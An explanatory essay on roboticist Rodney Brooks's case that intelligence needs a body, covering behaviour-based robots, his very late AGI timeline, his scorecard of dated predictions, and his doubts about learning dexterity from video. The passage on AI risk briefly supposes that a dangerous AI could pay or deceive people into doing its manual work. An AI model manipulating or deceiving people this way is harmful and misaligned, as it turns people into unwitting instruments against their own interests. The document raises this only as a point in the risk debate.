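# Rodney Brooks on how far away human-level AI is, and why he thinks intelligence needs a body

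## What does Brooks mean when he says that intelligence needs a body?

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who has spent some forty years building machines that move around among people. He took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks directed MIT's AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and then, until 2007, the larger laboratory that succeeded it. He also started iRobot, best known for the Roomba vacuum cleaner; Rethink Robotics, which by his account delivered thousands of upper-body humanoid robots to factories between 2012 and 2018; and Robust.AI, which makes robotic warehouse carts. He thinks human-level AI is at least many decades away, and perhaps centuries, largely because of what he believes a body contributes to a mind.

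Brooks uses "human-level AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with the full range of human abilities, including physical ones such as driving. Nearly all of today's candidates are neural networks. Each unit in a neural network takes in numbers xᵢ, multiplies each by an adjustable weight wᵢ, adds the results to a threshold a₀, and maps the total to a fixed range with a function f, so its output is f(a₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ). Engineers stack these units in layers and train the network on examples, tracing the error in each answer back through the layers and adjusting the weights to reduce it. In end-to-end learning, a single network learns the whole path from input to output, such as from camera images to motor commands, with few steps designed by hand. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with hundreds of billions of weights, trained on enormous amounts of text to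 predict the next word.

Brooks formed his views in the 1980s, when he was arguing against an older kind of AI. His argument makes more sense with that in mind.

### Robots without a map

When Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT in late 1984, the field had a standard method, which Brooks (1991) calls sense-model-plan-act in *Intelligence Without Reason*. The robot's sensors took in the scene, and a program turned the readings into a two- or three-dimensional model of the surroundings. A planner then worked out a path from the model alone, and the motors carried out the plan. Shakey, built at SRI in California in the late 1960s, worked this way, as did the Stanford Cart and the French robot Hilare.

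All three relied on large computers off the robot and on rooms that researchers had at least partly prepared for them, yet they were still excruciatingly slow. Most of the computing went into perception and building the model, and little went into planning. The robots also needed their surroundings to stay still. The Cart lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

Brooks stopped giving robots an internal model of the world. His slogan was "The world is its own best model", and he argued that a robot can rely on the world itself if it senses it often enough, because the world is always up to date and leaves nothing out. He replaced the single long chain from sensing to acting with several short ones, stacked in layers. Each layer links sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, and new layers can be added on top of the old ones without rewriting them. He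 named this design the subsumption architecture, and the wider approach is called behaviour-based robotics.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) uses his first robot, Allen, to show how the layers fit together. Allen had sonar, which measures distance by echo, and odometry, which tracks how far the wheels have carried the robot.

The bottom layer keeps the robot away from objects. It treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever returned it. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushes four times as hard as an object two metres away. The layer adds the pushes together, and if the total passes a threshold, the robot moves in that direction. If a person walks up to Allen from the north, the total points south and Allen moves south. A separate reflex halts the robot if something is right in front of it while it is rolling forward.

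With only this layer, Allen sits in the middle of an empty room indefinitely. The next layer makes it wander. About every ten seconds, this second layer picks a random heading, say east, and adds it to the push from the obstacles. The person is still to the north, so the sum points roughly south-east, and this replaces the bottom layer's "south". Allen still avoids obstacles because the push is part of the sum, and the stop reflex works as before.

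The top layer makes Allen explore. It uses the sonar to find a distant place, perhaps the open end of the room to the west, and produces a heading towards it. This heading replaces the random one from the wandering layer and, as the random one was, is added to the push from obstacles, so Allen seldom travels in exactly the direction the top layer set. The top layer uses odometry to track how Allen actually moved and sends down a correction.

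To override a lower layer, a higher layer taps into one of its wires. While messages arrive through the tap, they replace the lower layer's own messages and pass along the wire as if they had come from the original source. In the version Brooks described in 1990, each such message held control for two ticks of the program's clock, and in most of his robots a tick lasted 0.04 seconds. If the higher layer stopped sending messages, it would therefore lose control in less than a tenth of a second, and the simpler behaviour underneath would resume.

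Jonathan Connell, in the same laboratory, took the idea further with Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from people's desks. The parts of Herbert's program did not communicate with each other. A laser-based finder turned the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm's program monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Brooks reports that Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, navigated for many hours, and once did the entire job from search to return. That is a real achievement for a machine with no memory longer than three seconds, though one complete run is not much to generalise from.

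### The argument from evolutionary time

In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" and "Intelligence without Representation", a paper he finished in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks explains why he thinks avoiding chairs and grabbing cans is the way to reach human intelligence. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Human beings prove that intelligence is possible, and evolution produced them, so it is instructive to see how evolution spent its time.
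2. Evolution took very long to produce animals that can move about in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. It needed very little time to get from such animals to language and expert knowledge.
3. Where evolution took long, the problem was hard.
4. Moving and sensing are therefore the hard part. For a creature that can already do both, language and reason are "all rather simple".
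5. A builder of intelligent machines should start with moving and sensing too, and should tie any symbols the machine uses to sensors and motors that already work.

Here are the dates Brooks gives for the second step, with the share of life's history still to come at each.

| Milestone | Years ago | Share of 3.5 billion years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 100% |
| Photosynthetic plants | about 2.5 billion | 71% |
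| First fish and vertebrates | 550 million | 16% |
| Insects | 450 million | 13% |
| Reptiles | 370 million | 11% |
| Dinosaurs | 330 million | 9% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 7% |
| Primates | 120 million | 3% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 0.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.07% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 0.0005% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | 0.0001% |

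Palaeontologists would now date several of these events differently (the first dinosaurs to about 240 million years ago, for example), but the overall pattern is the same.

Brooks's timeline does not quite fit his conclusion, however. By his figures, 84% of the time had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Taken literally, this would make the living cell the hard part, and perception a late and fairly quick addition. The argument works better if it starts with the first fish, 550 million years ago. Over 99% of the time since then passed before humans appeared 2.5 million years ago.

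The third step is the weak one. Time measures difficulty only if evolution was working on the problem all along and at a steady rate, and evolution does not work towards anything. Abstract reasoning may have come late because few animals had any use for it. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) points out that people with language can pass on what they know far faster than genes can, and suggests that this might explain why the higher skills took so little time to develop. On that view, reasoning could have developed quickly even if it was hard. Brooks himself warns in *Intelligence Without Reason* that evolution patches together whatever already works, and that its solutions to much of intelligence may be "terribly suboptimal", which is a reason not to judge how hard an ability is to engineer by how long it took to evolve.

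Brooks also anticipates the objection that the same dates could show symbols were the key invention, since things moved so quickly once they existed. AI researchers could then skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replies that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than his own. That was a fair point about mobile robots in 1990, but it compares the two approaches on the kind of task where his was strongest, and he concedes elsewhere that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's.

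Better support comes from which tasks have proved easy and hard for computers. Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind the Stanford Cart, observed in the 1980s that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts at an adult level and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, needs no assumption about evolution. By 1991 the chess computer Deep Thought was competing well with grandmasters, while mobile robots struggled to get around office furniture. Much of this contrast remains. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks points out that a four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house and open doors with unfamiliar handles, which today's humanoid robots cannot do.

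The paradox supports Brooks's claim that bodily skill is harder to engineer than formal reasoning, but not his further claim that higher intellect requires bodily skill. Deep Thought, if it is relevant, is evidence against that second claim, because it played chess very well without a body. Brooks can answer that tree search on special chips is a poor model of human thought, and in 1991 few people disagreed. Language models, which also have no bodies, are a much harder case for him.

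### Situated, embodied, both or neither

In 1991 Brooks used the terms situatedness and embodiment for the two things he found missing from traditional AI. Situated robots, he wrote, "do not deal with abstract descriptions, but with the here and now", and the world directly influences what they do. Embodied robots have bodies through which they meet the world. Their actions are "part of a dynamic with the world" and immediately change what they sense.

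Brooks gave two reasons why a body matters. The first is that researchers can't assume away noisy sensors or slipping wheels when their machine has to cross a real floor. The second, deeper reason concerns how symbols get their meaning. A program can define symbols in terms of other symbols, but Brooks thinks the chain of definitions has to end outside the symbols, in physical contact with things.

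The two definitions sound alike, and Brooks admits as much. His January 2026 scorecard separates them with four cases:

- A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied. It has no surroundings to respond to.
- Someone throws a robot into the air. Its only sensor measures its own motion, and it swings its limbs to cancel its spin until a net catches it. This robot is embodied, since everything depends on the mass of its limbs and the forces they produce, but it is not situated, because it registers nothing of the place it is in.
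- A robotic face with cameras, microphones and a voice talks with a person and suits its words, tone and expression to how the person speaks and moves. It is situated but "not really embodied". It has a physical presence, yet it neither pushes on anything nor feels anything push back.
- A warehouse cart steers around people and vehicles, responds safely when somebody grabs it anywhere, and follows a light push on its handle however heavy its load. It is both. (This is Carter, the product of Brooks's own company.)

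The talking face shows that a machine can have a body and still not be embodied as Brooks now uses the word, because he requires a continuous exchange of forces. He took a similar view of text-only conversation in 1991. In Turing's test, a computer tries to pass for a person over a teletype, and Brooks described the test as totally disembodied but "somewhat situated", since the machine has to answer in good time.

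In the sentence he labels the most important in the whole scorecard, Brooks complains that current methods of training robots to walk and use their hands "are either ignoring or trying to zero out" the robots' inertias and forces. The resulting robots are merely situated, "just apps with legs and arms". He gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly person at home. It has to open a door with an unfamiliar latch and then control the door's inertia so that the door closes quietly. If the person suddenly reaches out for support, the robot has to give a little and still hold. A character in a video game never faces either problem, because nothing in the game has any weight that matters to the player.

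A robotics engineer could fairly object that many robots learn to walk in simulators that do calculate masses and contact forces. The disagreement is then over how accurately the simulators do this, and whether the robot can sense and control force once it leaves them. Brooks argues here from what the tasks require, and he offers no measurement of how much a particular training method leaves out. He argues in more detail about touch and the human hand.

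### What Kirsh thought the robots could not do

The most thorough early criticism of Brooks, by Kirsh, appeared in the same 1991 journal volume as "Intelligence without Representation". Kirsh thought that finding out how much a machine can do without reasoning could only do good, and he explained well why it can do so much. He noted that in a jigsaw puzzle, the pieces and the gap between them contain all the information a player needs. The player can try a piece, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Where the world guides action this closely, a creature can get by on perception.

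Kirsh denied that most of human life resembles a jigsaw. He listed kinds of activity in which the necessary information cannot be perceived: predicting what other people will do; taking precautions against something out of sight; following a recipe or taking advice, which means translating someone else's point of view into one's own; solving problems, such as how much paper will wrap a parcel; and creative activity such as conversation or music, which no stimulus dictates. Making tea involves both kinds of activity. Brooks's layers could handle pouring and stirring, but putting out enough cups for the guests and stacking the tray so that it stays stable on the walk to the parlour require thinking ahead.

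Kirsh argued that a creature needs concepts for these. A creature with the concept "red" can recognise what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider that something else might be red too. Concepts let it carry knowledge from one case to the next. A hand controller tuned to the red streak and shiny rim of a Coke can has no obvious way of recognising that a coffee cup can be grasped in much the same way. Kirsh concluded that any plausible household robot would have to use symbolic representations at least some of the time.

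In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks addressed the same charge without answering Kirsh by name. He wrote that he had never rejected representation altogether. He rejected central, symbolic models of the world but accepted partial ones built for a particular job. His best example was Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed to find its way around offices. Whenever Toto met a new landmark, an unused piece of its program came to represent that place and linked itself to the pieces for neighbouring places. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the piece for the destination. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the piece for the robot's current location, where it gave Toto a direction to travel in. Toto thus had a map and could plan a route without a central program using either.

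This is a good answer to part of Kirsh's list, because Toto does act on places beyond the reach of its sensors. But Toto doesn't deal with recipes, advice or other people's intentions, and Brooks acknowledged that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems. He still refused the obvious compromise of putting a symbolic reasoner on top of reactive layers. Some colleagues suspected that he privately accepted this compromise and was exaggerating for effect. He replied that he believed his approach could be extended to all of intelligence, including human thought. He said that thought and consciousness would "not need to be programmed in" and would emerge as robots dealt with a more complex world. He added that whether he was right was an empirical question.

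To test this idea, his group at MIT started work in 1992 on Cog, its first humanoid robot. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) describes the plan for a machine with vision, hearing, a voice and skilled hands, which a large parallel computer would control continuously. The robot would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience to do progressively more abstract tasks.

Cog completed the early part of that programme. Over the following decade it came to track moving objects with its eyes, reach towards things it saw, and turn a crank or play with a Slinky by letting its springy arms settle into the object's rhythm. It never progressed to abstract tasks. Kirsh could attribute this failure to the absence of concepts, and Brooks could blame a body and hands far cruder than a child's, so it does not settle their dispute. But it left Brooks's strongest claim, that thought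 would emerge from enough bodily experience, undemonstrated. In his predictions, Brooks does not expect to live to see a robot that understands its own existence, or other people, as a six-year-old does. The January 2026 scorecard also reproduces a slide from his talks of 1998, when Cog was six years old. He describes the slide as "pretty much the sales pitch" of today's humanoid robot companies.

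## When does he expect human-level AI, and how have his dated predictions fared?

In 2019 Brooks settled on the year 2300 for human-level AI. He had said 2200 shortly before, when the writer Martin Ford surveyed 18 people for a book published in 2018. Their answers averaged 2099, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks (2019) admits that he may have skewed the average a little; without his answer, it would be about 2093. He also writes that he wishes he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks.

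Brooks did not calculate either 2168 or 2300, and 2300 is best read as meaning very far off. In a lecture at Oxford in November 2018, Brooks (2018) called survey medians of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, "very optimistic". He suggested that it might take 150 years, until 2168, for somebody to find the right way of thinking about the problem. Earlier that year he had put the field at less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and added that he had made the number up.

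Brooks also exaggerates how far his predictions are from everyone else's. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he says he usually predicts "ten or twenty times longer" than the second most pessimistic person in a survey. That can't be true of Ford's survey. If the other 17 predictions average 2093, at least one of them was 2093 or later, which is 75 years from 2018. Brooks's prediction of 182 years is less than two and a half times that.

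More recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) from April and May 2026. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. After allowing for the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100, the year by which the experts give it even odds is between 2050 and 2065.

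The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It doesn't have to do physical tasks such as driving, cooking or lifting someone out of bed. A person could therefore consistently accept 2050 for that milestone and 2300 for Brooks's. But they would have to explain the 250-year gap, since people would surely use an AI that outperforms most engineers to develop robots.

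Brooks has never included an AGI date among the predictions he scores each year, so his yearly reviews don't test his view of when AGI will arrive. Some other forecasters revise their AGI dates as evidence comes in. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic.

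### The predictions he scores

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published three tables of dated predictions, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to score them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. "NET 2030" means something will happen no earlier than 2030, and "BY 2040" means it will have happened by 2040. Some entries have both a NET and a BY date. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

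The table below lists his AI and robotics predictions most relevant to intelligence. The last column shows their status in July 2026, when he retired the long tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct: language models, 2023 |
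| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Robot that delivers a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Called early as correct |
| Robot that physically helps the elderly with several tasks | NET 2028 | Called early as correct |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo yet; product dates "in real danger" |
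| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 "(I hope!)" | Open |
| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands its own existence, or people, as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

Brooks's table has no row for AGI. He wrote under the original table that no general intelligence would appear suddenly, and that AI would consist of separate solutions to separate problems "for a long, long time to come". The last row comes closest to AGI, and he can't confirm it until 2050.

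Brooks is proud of the first row, with some reason. In 2018 he said that the next big thing would be something researchers had already published papers about, and the paper behind today's language models had come out in June 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concedes that he was lucky with the date and had no idea the next big thing would be language models. He had told a reader in January 2018 that deep learning techniques were here to stay and that he was predicting a new "poster child" for AI, so he had already addressed the possible objection that language models are deep learning on a larger scale and therefore not "beyond" it.

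Brooks judges his prediction about a conversational agent more harshly than he needs to. In January 2024 he decided that half of it had come true, because ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation without falling into recognisable patterns. The other half required memory, and the model kept nothing beyond the text of the current exchange. Two years later he wrote that he had been too optimistic, and that language models would need some added mechanism for remembering episodes.

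By then the main chatbots had one. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a store of saved facts about each user in 2024 and let it draw on past conversations in 2025, and Google and Anthropic added similar features. The software keeps notes or searches old chats and adds the relevant text to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. This memory is crude and often misses things. But Brooks's 2018 entry required only an agent that "carries long term context", deployed in 2025, and on that wording he could have claimed he was right. In 2026 he applied a stricter standard, to his own disadvantage, and required an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds".

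Brooks took little risk in judging his predictions about delivery and elder-care robots correct before their deadline. Each could fail only if somebody deployed such a robot by the end of 2027, and in July 2026 he knew of no plausible demonstration of doorstep delivery and no repeatable demonstration of even one of the elder-care tasks. He says he was far too hopeful in 2018 that governments would pay for the basic research.

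### How much a good score proves

Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that Brooks's predictions had "held up very well". They have up to a point, but most of them were hard to get wrong. A NET prediction fails only if the thing arrives early, so anybody who had written "NET 2100" next to every robot in the table above would have a perfect record on those rows today. Brooks saw part of the problem. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, used pale blue to mark predictions whose NET date had safely passed but which still hadn't come true years later. In the same scorecard he admitted for the first time that he had been too pessimistic, because venture capitalists had seen through the deep-learning hype sooner than he expected, and that he had written that prediction in a bad temper.

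Brooks's predictions look better when compared with other people's. He keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made in 2017 or earlier. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks predicted there would be zero, and he was right. That prediction was better than any of his "no earlier than" dates, because a single car would have refuted it.

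Brooks gave no test for several of the predictions that are still open. When a reader asked in 2018 how to define a dexterous hand, he joked that he would know one when he shook hands with it. Next to the entry about a mouse, he wrote that he would need a new blog post to explain it. Another reader pointed out that, for the entry about a dog, a robot only has to *seem* like one, which leaves room for shortcuts. That reader thought robots could give people something like a pet's company within five years.

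The bigger worry is a category he introduced in January 2025, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something looks like what he predicted but isn't, in his view, what companies had promised. In the same update he noted that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points. He wrote that it was there "8 years earlier than I predicted", but with humans in the loop.

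Driverless taxis still rely on people, and Brooks counts three groups of them: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo acknowledged the backlog and said it would update the cars to act more decisively in an outage.

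Whether this disqualifies the service depends on which of Brooks's rules one uses. In January 2019 he required that no human be in the car as a driver "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's remote staff don't steer; Brooks says they give "high level commands". In May 2019 he listed three conditions for an autonomous taxi: no safety driver, a paying public that chooses its destination, and ordinary streets with human drivers on them. Waymo now meets all three, but he also said passengers must be able to go wherever a normal taxi would take them, and Waymo still sometimes refuses to drop him at his house.

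In July 2026 he relaxed the rule for another prediction, that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028, by counting services with remote helpers. The prediction was still safe. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove it wrong. But under the same relaxed rule, his 2032 prediction would be wrong by eight years. The relaxed rule would also put an older prediction in doubt, about the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major city. His original table dated that no earlier than 2022, though his 2026 versions give no earlier than 2021. In October 2020 Waymo opened a public service with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks refused to count it because remote staff were watching the cars.

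Brooks was probably far too pessimistic in one of his predictions, the one about driving in city traffic. This miss is awkward because city driving is among the few items on his lists where a machine has to cope with the open physical world.

Even a perfect score on Brooks's dated predictions would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and someone who expects it in 2300 would both have been confident in 2018 that no robot would be caring for the elderly by 2026. If both gave that prediction a 95% chance of being right, then by Bayes' rule its success doesn't change the odds between their views. Brooks's record is good evidence that robots take longer to arrive than their makers promise, but it can't yet show whether AGI is decades or centuries away.

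### Four speeds

Brooks answers that he predicts how fast technologies are developed and deployed, and that he never claimed to foresee inventions. He thinks other forecasters go wrong by confusing one speed with another. He described four such speeds in August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*.

A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, the version today's networks use from 1960, and the breakthrough in image recognition from 2012. Hype builds much faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost every AI advertisement on them was about agents. Software typically takes twenty years or more to deploy at scale, and hardware takes longer. He first heard a talk about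 a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale.

This is a useful corrective for anyone who sees a demonstration and expects a new economy in two years, but there are exceptions. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks himself. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always want to believe they live at a special time. People often do want to believe that, but the reader's motives don't show that the cycles are as long as ever.

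The scheme also fits his AGI date badly. Whether human-level AI exists is a question about research, the first of the four. At twenty years per idea, with each idea depending on the one before, it would take about nine missing ideas to get from 2026 to 2200, and about fourteen to reach 2300. If each took eighty years, as neural networks arguably did, two would nearly reach 2200. Brooks may believe that many ideas are missing and must come in sequence, but he has never said how many. He sounded less sure in November 2026. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) grants machine learning "tremendous success after success" and compares it to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for two centuries and then stopped being the answer to new problems. He asks how far current methods can go and answers, "We do not know," which means he can't be very confident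 of 2300.

### Driving as a lower bound

His most explicit argument for a late date is the one from 2019 about cars. It goes like this.

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. AGI therefore can't arrive before machines can drive as people do.
3. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then headed the start-up Aurora, put driverless cars 30 to 50 years away.
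4. AGI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away, and probably much further, because driving takes far less than the whole of human intelligence.

The second step holds, given that Brooks counts driving among the abilities AGI must have. Several readers objected that cities could rebuild their roads to suit driverless cars. He rightly replied that this was irrelevant, since the comparison is with what people can do on existing roads.

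But Brooks's conclusion that Ford's respondents were "on average wildly optimistic" was too strong. Counting from 2019, Urmson's range runs from 2049 to 2069, and the respondents' average of 2099 is thirty years after it ends. Brooks's view that 2099 is too early depends on his further belief that driving is "a very low bound", and he didn't say how low or why.

The third step has a worse problem, because it uses a deployment time to date a research result, two things Brooks himself later distinguished. A reader replied with several of Urmson's interviews, in one of which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks insisted that Urmson was talking about level 5, the industry's term for a car that can drive on any road at any time without human help, and that the early deployments would fall short of it. He was right about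 the early deployments. But in that interview, and in the article Brooks had cited, the 30 to 50 years is how long driverless cars will take to spread. A lower bound on AGI needs the date when a machine can first drive like a person, which could be decades before such machines are widespread.

Seven years on, the evidence is mixed. When Brooks wrote in 2019, every autonomous car on public roads had a safety driver, by his account. Waymo now carries paying passengers without one, which is a great deal of progress on a problem he expected to take decades. But nobody claims level 5, and in May 2026 Waymo pulled back from freeways after a number of safety incidents. In November 2025, an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house while a nine-foot load was hanging off the back. A human driver would have understood the scene at once. Brooks walked at the car three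 times to make it go away before it turned round and left, and he infers that a remote human had told it to. The companies don't publish how often their cars need such help, though that would be the most informative figure. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles.

AI might also overtake people at most other work before it can drive anywhere a person can. Brooks's argument would still technically hold, because by his definition such a system wouldn't be AGI. But it would be little help in predicting when AI will transform science or office work, which is what most people who ask about AGI want to know. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked about that kind of system, which could arrive before AI can drive that well.

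### Is it too early to worry?

Brooks wrote in 2019 that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about its promises or threats. He expected climate change and an ageing population to force people to re-engineer the world long before AGI arrives, and he thought nobody could yet predict what that world would be like. At Oxford he was ruder, saying he felt sorry for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous, because Bostrom was afraid of so many things. He also argued that a superintelligence that meant to do away with people would have to take over all the manufacturing they do with their hands, and that robots couldn't do that work.

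The computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, has replied that the time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting forty-nine years to act. Brooks could say that astronomers know what an asteroid is and where it is going, whereas nobody knows what AGI will look like. That is a fair reason to doubt detailed plans made now for the machines of 2300, but a poor reason to do nothing if there is a real chance that AGI arrives in 2050, which his record so far doesn't rule out. His point about hands also assumes that a dangerous AI would have to do its own manual work, when it might pay people to do it or deceive them into doing it.

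## Why does he doubt that more data and computing power will give robots human hands?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), argues that AI researchers keep making the same mistake. They build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, until somebody with more computing power and less theory overtakes them. Sutton drew his examples from seventy years of AI research. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Statistical speech recognition beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks beat vision programs that looked for edges. Sutton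 concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

Within a week, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to another part of the process. The best image-labelling networks of the time used convolution, in which one small set of weights slides across the whole picture, so the network responds to a cat in the same way wherever it appears. People designed convolution, and they also choose the rest of the network, plan its training and label its examples. Brooks added that a network might need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

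Sutton and Brooks disagreed less than they seemed to. Sutton had already granted that vision networks keep convolution, which he thought was a very small thing to build in. Later work favours Sutton here. In 2020 a team at Google trained image networks that used almost no convolution, and with enough pictures these networks matched or beat the best convolutional ones. Brooks had called it "pedantic to the extreme" to make a network learn such a thing for itself. His point about expense has held up better, since a new language model can now cost billions of dollars to train, though companies have so far been willing to pay.

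### Recording a touch

In September 2025 Brooks applied the same argument to humanoid robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Figure and Tesla, two of the companies building them, had announced that they would teach robots manual skills from video. Tesla's workers were wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Brooks predicts that this approach will fail. He starts with three successes of end-to-end learning and asks what engineers did to the data before learning began.

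Before passing sound to the network, speech recognition software typically samples the microphone 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that carry consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who worked out which parts of a voice listeners could do without so that they could fit more calls onto a wire.

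For images, the computer arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, so that neighbouring points stay neighbours, and then applies convolution. Kunihiko Fukushima based convolution in the 1970s on cells that neuroscientists had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. For text, a program splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "ing", and English needs roughly 50,000 of them. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which is 12,288 numbers long in GPT-3. Tokens that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings.

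In all three cases, Brooks argues, people had already learned to record the signal, store it, and replay it to someone elsewhere. Nobody has done this for touch. Human dexterity depends on touch and force, which video of moving hands doesn't record, so training on more video won't help.

Brooks's claim that learning needs a hand-engineered front end is shaky. Embeddings are a poor example, because GPT-style models learn them along with everything else. Speech networks can also work without the frequency bands, since researchers at Facebook trained one on the raw sound wave in 2020. Brooks combines this claim with a much stronger one about recording. We know that the sound on a phone line contains what a listener needs because the listener understands it, but nobody can check touch data that way.

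This stronger claim doesn't contradict Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which concerns how much knowledge researchers should build into a program. A robot that learned everything for itself would still need sensors that registered what mattered, and a camera might be the wrong sensor.

A reader of the essay objected that sceptics once said the same about language. They argued that words refer to things, so a machine with no experience of those things would never master language. LLMs then did very well on text alone, which Brooks admits surprised him. But an LLM trains on text and produces text, whereas a robot that trains on video has to produce forces. Video doesn't record forces, so the robot has to infer them from how things bend and slip on screen.

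More data and computing power may be enough for some tasks. Many robots now learn from operators who steer them remotely, and if an operator can do a job through a camera feed, the feed must contain enough information for that job. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of this method. Operators record an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate them. The operators feel no force from the robot's wrists and nothing from its fingertips, and they can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson guesses that the results are accurate to one to three centimetres. Despite these limits, the method works for handling towels and T-shirts, but it doesn't work for buttoning a shirt.

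### Lighting a match with numb fingers

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, according to 1979 research that Brooks cites. The receptors come in four types, which differ in whether they respond to a small or large patch of skin and whether they adapt quickly or slowly to steady pressure. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and tension.

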